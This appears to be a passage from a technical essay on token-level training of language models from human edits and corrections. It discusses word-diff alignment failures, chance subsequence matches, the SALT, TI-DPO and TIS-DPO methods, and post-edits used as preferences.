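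Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, avoid that gap by sampling 64 continuations from every token of a wrong solution. They look for the first token from which no continuation succeeds and after which the success rate stays below 5%. In one example, the token is "owed", and replacing it with a word such as "paid" makes a correct answer much more likely. The method requires about 581,000 extra tokens per solution on grade-school problems and 7.6 million on harder ones.

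These critical tokens often differ from the ones people mark as errors. The two differed in 65 of 100 grade-school solutions and 87 of 100 harder ones. In the harder set, the critical token came before the marked error 56 times and after it 31 times. A model can start on a bad approach before it writes anything false, and it can sometimes recover from a false statement. A trainer therefore has to decide whether to penalize the wrong words or the words that lead to failure.

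To reduce computation, Lin and colleagues train one model on correct solutions and another on wrong ones, then look for tokens to which the second assigns a much higher probability than the first. They estimate that this takes 0.002% of the computation of the full search. This estimate is too low because it counts processing a whole solution the same as generating one token, and leaves out the 64 solutions per problem they sampled to train the two models. With these token weights, DPO averaged 77.2% on grade-school problems across three models. Plain DPO averaged 70.5% or 71.3%, depending on the starting model, and DPO with an added likelihood loss averaged 75.4%.

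When a corrected version exists, a trainer could use a test that takes much less compute and needs no new continuations or answer checker. The model processes each text once and assigns a probability to each changed word in its own context. If 190 is likely after 170 and 200 is likely after 180, the second correction probably follows from the first and needs no penalty. If the editor's word is unlikely even after the earlier corrections, it probably fixes a separate mistake. The test can't detect a separate mistake when the model assigns high probability to both the wrong word and its correction.

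## Rewrites too large for an alignment to explain

A word diff marks some words as unchanged even when the two texts are unrelated. Suppose a model writes "the scan of the left lung shows no sign of infection". The doctor deletes the sentence and writes "the patient stopped the tablets because of nausea and has no plan to restart". The two sentences have a common subsequence of three words, so the diff marks only eight of the draft's 11 words as changed.

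Three sets of kept words tie for the best alignment: "the", "the" and "no"; "the", "of" and "no"; or "the", "the" and "of". The words in all three match only by coincidence. SALT rewards the draft words that the alignment keeps, so two of the three choices would make "no" more likely after "the scan of the left lung shows", even though the doctor rejected that statement.

An alignment algorithm returns the alignment with the smallest edit distance, however large that distance is. It has no separate output for unrelated texts.

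### How much two unrelated texts share

When two random sequences have one of k equally likely symbols at every position, the average length of their longest common subsequence grows in proportion to the length of the sequences. If we cut both sequences into blocks of ten symbols, each pair of corresponding blocks has some matches on average. Combining these matches keeps them in the same order in both sequences, so twice as many blocks give at least twice as many matches on average.

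Nobody knows the exact proportion, even for a two-symbol alphabet, but there are proven bounds. *Upper bounds on the average edit distance between two random strings* (Rosenfeld, 2024) improves several of them and also gives bounds for Levenshtein distance. *Improved Lower Bounds on the Expected Length of Longest Common Subsequences* (Heineman, Miller and colleagues, 2024) gives the lower bound for two symbols.

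| Equally likely symbols | Longest common subsequence, share of length | Levenshtein distance, share of length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79–83% | 17–32% |
| 4 | 61–71% | 36–57% |
| 8 | 46–58% | 52–75% |

The last column also gives a lower bound on how many symbols a Levenshtein alignment keeps. If two texts of n symbols have distance D, any alignment with D edits keeps at least n − D symbols. With an alphabet of eight symbols, a Levenshtein alignment therefore keeps at least a quarter of a random sequence on average, and a word diff keeps nearly half.

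These limits apply to very long sequences, and short ones share less. For sequences made of two symbols, Ning and Choi (2013), in *Systematic assessment of the expected length, variance and distribution of Longest Common Subsequences*, calculated a share of 56% at length 2 and 72% at length 15. In their simulations it reached 78% at length 100, with a standard deviation of under three symbols. *Longest common subsequences in binary sequences* (2013) gives a bound showing that large departures from the average are rare in long sequences. At length 10,000, the chance of a departure of more than 600 symbols is at most about 2%.

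English has a vocabulary far larger than eight symbols. Kiwi, Loebl and Matoušek proved in *Expected length of the longest common subsequence for large alphabets* that the share approaches 2/√k as the number of symbols, k, grows. With 10,000 equally common words, it would be only about 2%.

But words are not equally common. *On the limiting law of the length of the longest common and increasing subsequences* (2019) points out that the share can't be lower than the frequency of the most common symbol. If "the" makes up 5% of both texts, a diff can match nearly all its copies in order, so the share is already about 5%. Other function words raise it further. Suppose 30% of the words in both texts come from a list of eight equally common function words. Ignoring all other words leaves two random sequences over eight symbols, which share at least 46% of their length. That is about 14% of all the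 words, not counting matches between content words.

Longer texts have the same problem, because the number of accidental matches grows with length. At 14%, the diff would wrongly count 14 words as kept in a 100-word response and 140 in a 1,000-word response, most of them function words. In a complete rewrite, the diff therefore tends to mark the nouns and verbs as changed and leave some function words unmarked, regardless of which words the editor objected to.

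No formula correctly predicts the share of words a diff keeps by chance in clinical notes or essays, because real sentences are not random draws. *A Central Limit Theorem for the Length of the Longest Common Subsequences* (2014) notes that the proportion depends on how often each symbol occurs. A trainer can instead measure it by aligning each draft with the corrected version of a different draft of similar length and calculating the share of words the diff keeps.

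### Summaries that nobody edited

Yao and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for a substitute for doctors' edits, which are hard to collect. They took reference summaries that people had written without seeing the model's draft and treated them as corrections of that draft, calling them imitation edits. In the clinical data, 45.59% of the tokens in the references had no match in the draft, compared with 6.17% in the notes that doctors had edited.

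They therefore filtered the marks before training:

1. Penalize unmatched tokens of the draft only in runs of two or more. A changed mask of 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 becomes 0 0 0 0 1 1 0.
2. Discard the pair if more than 60% of the draft's tokens count as changed.

The filters lowered the share of changed tokens to 19.07% and cost 21.38% of the data.

For the main test, Yao and colleagues trained the model on about 3,000 summaries it had not seen, then tested it on the rest of the same collection. CNN/Daily Mail and XSum are collections of news articles with summaries. The table shows ROUGE-1, which measures shared words.

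| Collection | Starting model | References only (likelihood) | References and drafts (SALT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical conversations | 36.01 | 36.09 | 36.57 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 36.44 | 36.97 | 37.59 |
| XSum | 17.40 | 26.56 | 27.03 |

SALT beats likelihood training by about half a point in every row, nearly as much as it gained from doctors' real edits. The model in the last row had first been trained to summarize CNN articles. Training it on XSum's style lowered its CNN score from 36.24 to 26.02 with likelihood training and to 28.64 with SALT.

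The three gains are consistent, but they don't show that the marks were right. In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues reused the clinical summaries the model had already trained on. Training on the references again lowered ROUGE-1 from 36.07 to 35.77, training on both references and drafts gave 36.16, and training on the drafts alone gave 37.39. They think the model had begun to overfit the references. But if about four fifths of the draft's tokens count as kept, training on drafts mostly rewards the model for repeating itself, which could explain some of the gain. A run with the same number of marks in random places would have settled whether it did.

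Comparing a translation with an independently written reference can mark correct words as errors. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler compared people's error marks with marks simulated from a reference translation. The simulation marked the German words for "Hazara population" as an error, although they were a valid translation.

### The two thresholds

Yao and colleagues report no results without the filters or with other settings, so the values of two tokens and 60% are based only on judgment.

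They ignore single tokens because these are often punctuation marks or plural endings, while longer runs are more likely to be invented facts. But "left" in place of "right" is also a single token in most vocabularies, as is a "no" that should not be there. The filter also moves single tokens into the kept group, where SALT rewards them. In the aspirin sentence, the mask 0 1 1 0 1 would become 0 1 1 0 0, and SALT would reward "daily" although the doctor removed it. Whether a wrong word counts as a run can depend on the tokenizer. If "salbutamol" is four tokens and "mild" is one, the filter keeps the penalty on "salbutamol" and drops it on "mild".

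Some arithmetic shows how much this filter must have removed. Even if every token in the discarded pairs had changed, the average for the remaining pairs would still be about 31%. Only the filter on single tokens can explain the rest of the drop to 19.07%, so it must have cleared more than a third of the remaining marks. (This assumes that both averages are over pairs and count the same kind of token, which the paper leaves unclear.)

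The filter would have much the same effect on marks placed at random. If a third of the tokens were marked at random, 44% of the marks would have no marked neighbor, and clearing them would reduce the share of marked tokens from 33% to about 19%. The reported figures are therefore not evidence that the filter picks out punctuation and plurals in particular.

The 60% limit removes the worst pairs, but it can also discard good pairs when the text is short, as most sections of these notes are. Changing "possible mild asthma" to "asthma since childhood" alters two of the draft's three words, or 67%, so the filter would discard the pair even though a word diff marks it correctly. The limit is also calculated only from the draft. If the reference is much longer, many of the draft's words can match by accident, and the pair passes.

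Discarding a pair also wastes a good summary, perhaps for the conversations where the model did worst. A trainer could instead keep the reference for ordinary likelihood training and leave out only the marks on the draft.

Yao and colleagues warn that the alignment may reward or penalize the wrong tokens when there are many complex edits. They also say their experiments don't show that imitation edits can replace real ones.

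### Aligning sentences before words

One way to limit accidental matches is to stop words from matching across unrelated sentences:

1. Split both texts into sentences.
2. Score every pair of sentences by the share of content words they have in common.
3. Align the sentences with the usual table, leaving a sentence unpaired if no partner scores above a set limit.
4. Run the word diff only within paired sentences.

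In the scan example, the two sentences share no content words, so they stay unpaired and "no" gets no reward. If the note's next sentence is "continue aspirin" in both versions, the diff still keeps that sentence.

The method needs a rule for unpaired sentences. Penalizing every word in them would penalize even "the" and "of", so it is probably better to leave these sentences unmarked. A sentence that the editor split, merged or moved can also end up without a partner, and a heavily reworded one may fall just below the limit. SALT, FIGA and BMC all align tokens directly, so their results don't show how much pairing sentences first would help.

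### Measuring or recording the editor's work

Compression can measure a rewrite without aligning individual words. A compression program saves space by storing a repeated passage as a reference to its earlier occurrence. If it has already read the draft, it needs little space to store long passages that the editor kept or moved, and more to store new text. A moved paragraph therefore adds little to the total size, but a lot to the Levenshtein distance.

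*Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024) proposes an edit distance based on changes to whole substrings. On real data, it tracked the time and effort people spent on editing more closely than traditional measures did. It is a reasonable way to sort light edits from heavy ones, but it produces a number rather than a mask. Effort is also a poor guide to where the errors are, because adding a missing "no" takes a second, while polishing a correct paragraph can take several minutes.

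Recording the edits as the editor makes them would avoid much of the guesswork. A log records which "very" the editor deleted and whether a phrase was cut and pasted. In the scan example, it would record that the doctor deleted the whole sentence before typing a new one, so none of the shared words could count as kept. Yao and colleagues had to use alignment because their editing app did not log keystrokes. Logging would leave the rest of SALT's training unchanged, but they point out that it would add a lot of engineering work to the product.

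A log has its own errors because it records how a person typed. If a doctor selects "possible mild asthma" and types "asthma since childhood", the log marks "asthma" as changed, although a diff would keep it. The log also includes the editor's typing mistakes and changes of mind. A trainer could use the log to identify passages the editor replaced outright, and a diff to find the changes elsewhere. Kreutzer and colleagues logged clicks and keystrokes, but only to measure effort, so there is still no comparison between a model trained on logged edits and one trained on aligned edits.

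### Asking people to mark the errors

If people mark the wrong words directly, the texts don't have to be aligned. Kreutzer and colleagues had ten people correct some sentences in English-to-German translations of TED talks and mark the wrong words in others. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one, and people changed more than twice as many words as they marked. They left 26% of sentences untouched when marking but only 0.3% when correcting, which suggests that people asked to correct a text tend to change things that were not wrong.

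The agreement scores were 0.201 for marks and 0.542 for corrections, where 1 is perfect agreement. They compare only the share of words each person marked or changed in a sentence, so they can't show whether two people chose the same words. Marks also can't indicate a missing word or wrong word order, and several participants asked for a way to do so.

The next table gives the results of training on about 1,000 sentences of each kind, measured against independent reference translations. A lower TER is better.

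| Training | TER | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 23.9 |
| Corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 |
| Marks, with rewards and penalties | 57.4 | 24.6 |
| Marks, with rewards only | 57.5 | 24.4 |
| Random marks | 58.1 | 24.1 |
| One weight per sentence, from the marks | 57.6 | 24.5 |

Marks worked as well as the full set of corrections. They worked better than a subset containing a fifth of the corrections, which took about as much effort to collect as the marks.

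In the last two rows, random marks achieved nearly half of the improvement in TER, and giving every word of a sentence the same weight, based on how many words people had marked, achieved most of it. So knowing which words were wrong helped only a little more than knowing how many were wrong. The tests may understate the difference because they rely on independent references.

### Weighting tokens without comparing the texts

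Some versions of DPO estimate how much each token matters without a diff, so even a complete rewrite can't cause accidental matches. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, call their version TI-DPO. It weights each response separately:

1. Feed the response to the model and find the highest score it gives to any next token at the end.
2. Measure how strongly that score reacts to a small change in each earlier token.
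3. Mix these values with a bell curve that peaks in the middle of the response.
4. Use the result as token weights in DPO.

The bell curve gives the first and last tokens about 14% as much weight as the middle one. This is meant to counteract language models' tendency to neglect the middle of a long text. A second loss pulls newly generated text toward the preferred response and away from the rejected one.

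TI-DPO averaged 62.3 across six benchmarks and three base models, compared with 57.7 for plain DPO and 62.1 for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method without token weights. TI-DPO takes extra computation and did slightly worse than GRPO on reasoning tasks.

Yang and colleagues also tested the method on one small model with parts removed. Averaged over their six categories, the full method scores 60.7, compared with 56.6 for equal weights and 55.2 for random weights. The weights clearly matter, but removing only the bell curve, which contains no information about errors, also lowers the average, to 58.5.

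For corrected texts, the main objection is that a token can influence the end of a response without being wrong. In the pens example, the mistake at 170 strongly influences what follows, but the correct numbers "12" and "15" might too. The bell curve would also reduce the weight of a mistake in the opening words. None of the benchmarks in this comparison tests whether the weights fall on words an editor would change.

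*TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to looking for errors. It uses two models, one that leans toward preferred responses and one that leans toward rejected ones. A token in the rejected response gets more weight if the second model finds it much more likely than the first does. The method limits the weights so that a few extreme tokens don't dominate. It averaged 61.1 in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. The weights still depend on how well the two models have learned the difference between good and bad responses, and the models may learn a difference in style as readily as one in accuracy.

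### Treating the pair as one preference

A trainer can also skip locating the errors and use only the fact that the editor preferred the new text. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024) tried this with translations in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, treating each post-edit as the preferred response and the machine translation as the rejected one. Their team had earlier penalized the words marked by a token diff. They argue that these preferences are reliable by construction, because the editor wrote the new version to improve on the old one.

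They used IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two texts' log-probabilities instead of an ever larger one. The table shows how often the trained model gave the post-edit a higher average log-probability than the machine translation. It also shows scores from XCOMET-XL, a program that rates translations, used here without a reference translation.

| Training | Post-edit favored, German | Post-edit favored, Russian | XCOMET, German | XCOMET, Russian |
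|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.80% | 59.49% | 94.33 | 85.50 |
| Likelihood on post-edits | 61.65% | 57.22% | 95.63 | 95.29 |
| IPO | 68.27% | 62.28% | 95.87 | 89.65 |
| Likelihood, then IPO | 69.87% | 63.04% | 95.87 | 95.62 |

Likelihood training on the post-edits also made the uncorrected translations more likely, because the two texts are so similar. In Russian, the likelihood of the uncorrected translations rose more than that of the post-edits. IPO widened the gap in likelihood between the two texts in both languages.

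In Russian, however, a model trained with IPO alone did far worse than one trained on likelihood. The starting model often translated its instructions instead of the source sentence, and training it to compare two texts did little to teach it the task. Misra and colleagues saw a similar failure when they used plain DPO on heavily edited summaries. Adding a likelihood loss fixed the problem in both cases, so combining the two losses is safer when the editor has rewritten most of the text.

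Berger and colleagues point out a weakness of aiming for the same gap in every pair. If two texts share a long opening, the tokens after it have to produce the whole gap, while in a complete rewrite every token contributes. A one-word correction near the end therefore puts heavy pressure on a few tokens, some of which the editor kept. An alignment handles such edits well. In the scan example, however, preference training lowers the probability of the rejected sentence as a whole and never rewards "no" for an accidental match.

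This suggests using token marks for small edits and whole-text preferences for large ones. Berger and colleagues didn't compare their new method with their earlier one, so the best edit size at which to switch is unknown.

### Signs that a diff no longer locates errors

A trainer can check for trouble before training, using only the texts and the diff.

| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Share of words kept, compared with mismatched pairs | little or no difference |
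| Share of function words among the kept words | much higher than in the draft as a whole |
| Average length of the kept runs | only one or two words |
| Disagreement between two alignments | a large part of the marks |

The share of changed words is the easiest measure to compute, but it has to be compared with the share for mismatched pairs. If the diff keeps 40% of a draft, that is far above the baseline when mismatched pairs keep 10%, but only slightly above it when they keep 35%.

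The length of the kept runs shows whether a rewrite is confined to one place. If an editor replaces a 200-word paragraph in the middle of a 500-word note, the diff keeps about 300 words, nearly all of them in two long runs. If the editor instead changes two words in every five throughout the note, the diff keeps about the same number, but in runs of two or three. In the first case, the marks outside the paragraph are still reliable. A trainer should therefore compute these measurements for each passage and drop only the marks in the passages that fail. Short runs also broke up the wrong clauses in the Chinese translations that Yang, Meng and colleagues studied, where small words matched inside a larger error.

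One can measure disagreement by running two alignment programs, or by running one program twice, the second time with the words of both texts in reverse order, which often breaks ties differently. The disagreement is the number of words that only one of the two alignments marks, divided by the number that at least one marks. It is zero for an edit with a single sensible alignment. In the scan example, two of the tied alignments can disagree on four words out of ten.

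These tests detect bad alignments, not unnecessary or cascading edits. In the pens example, every alignment agrees on both numbers.

None of the four measurements has an established limit. One way to set limits is to have people mark the errors in about a hundred drafts from the same source, sort the drafts by each measurement, and find where the diff's marks stop matching the human ones. Pairs beyond that point can still be used for likelihood training and as whole-text preferences, but without penalties on single words.
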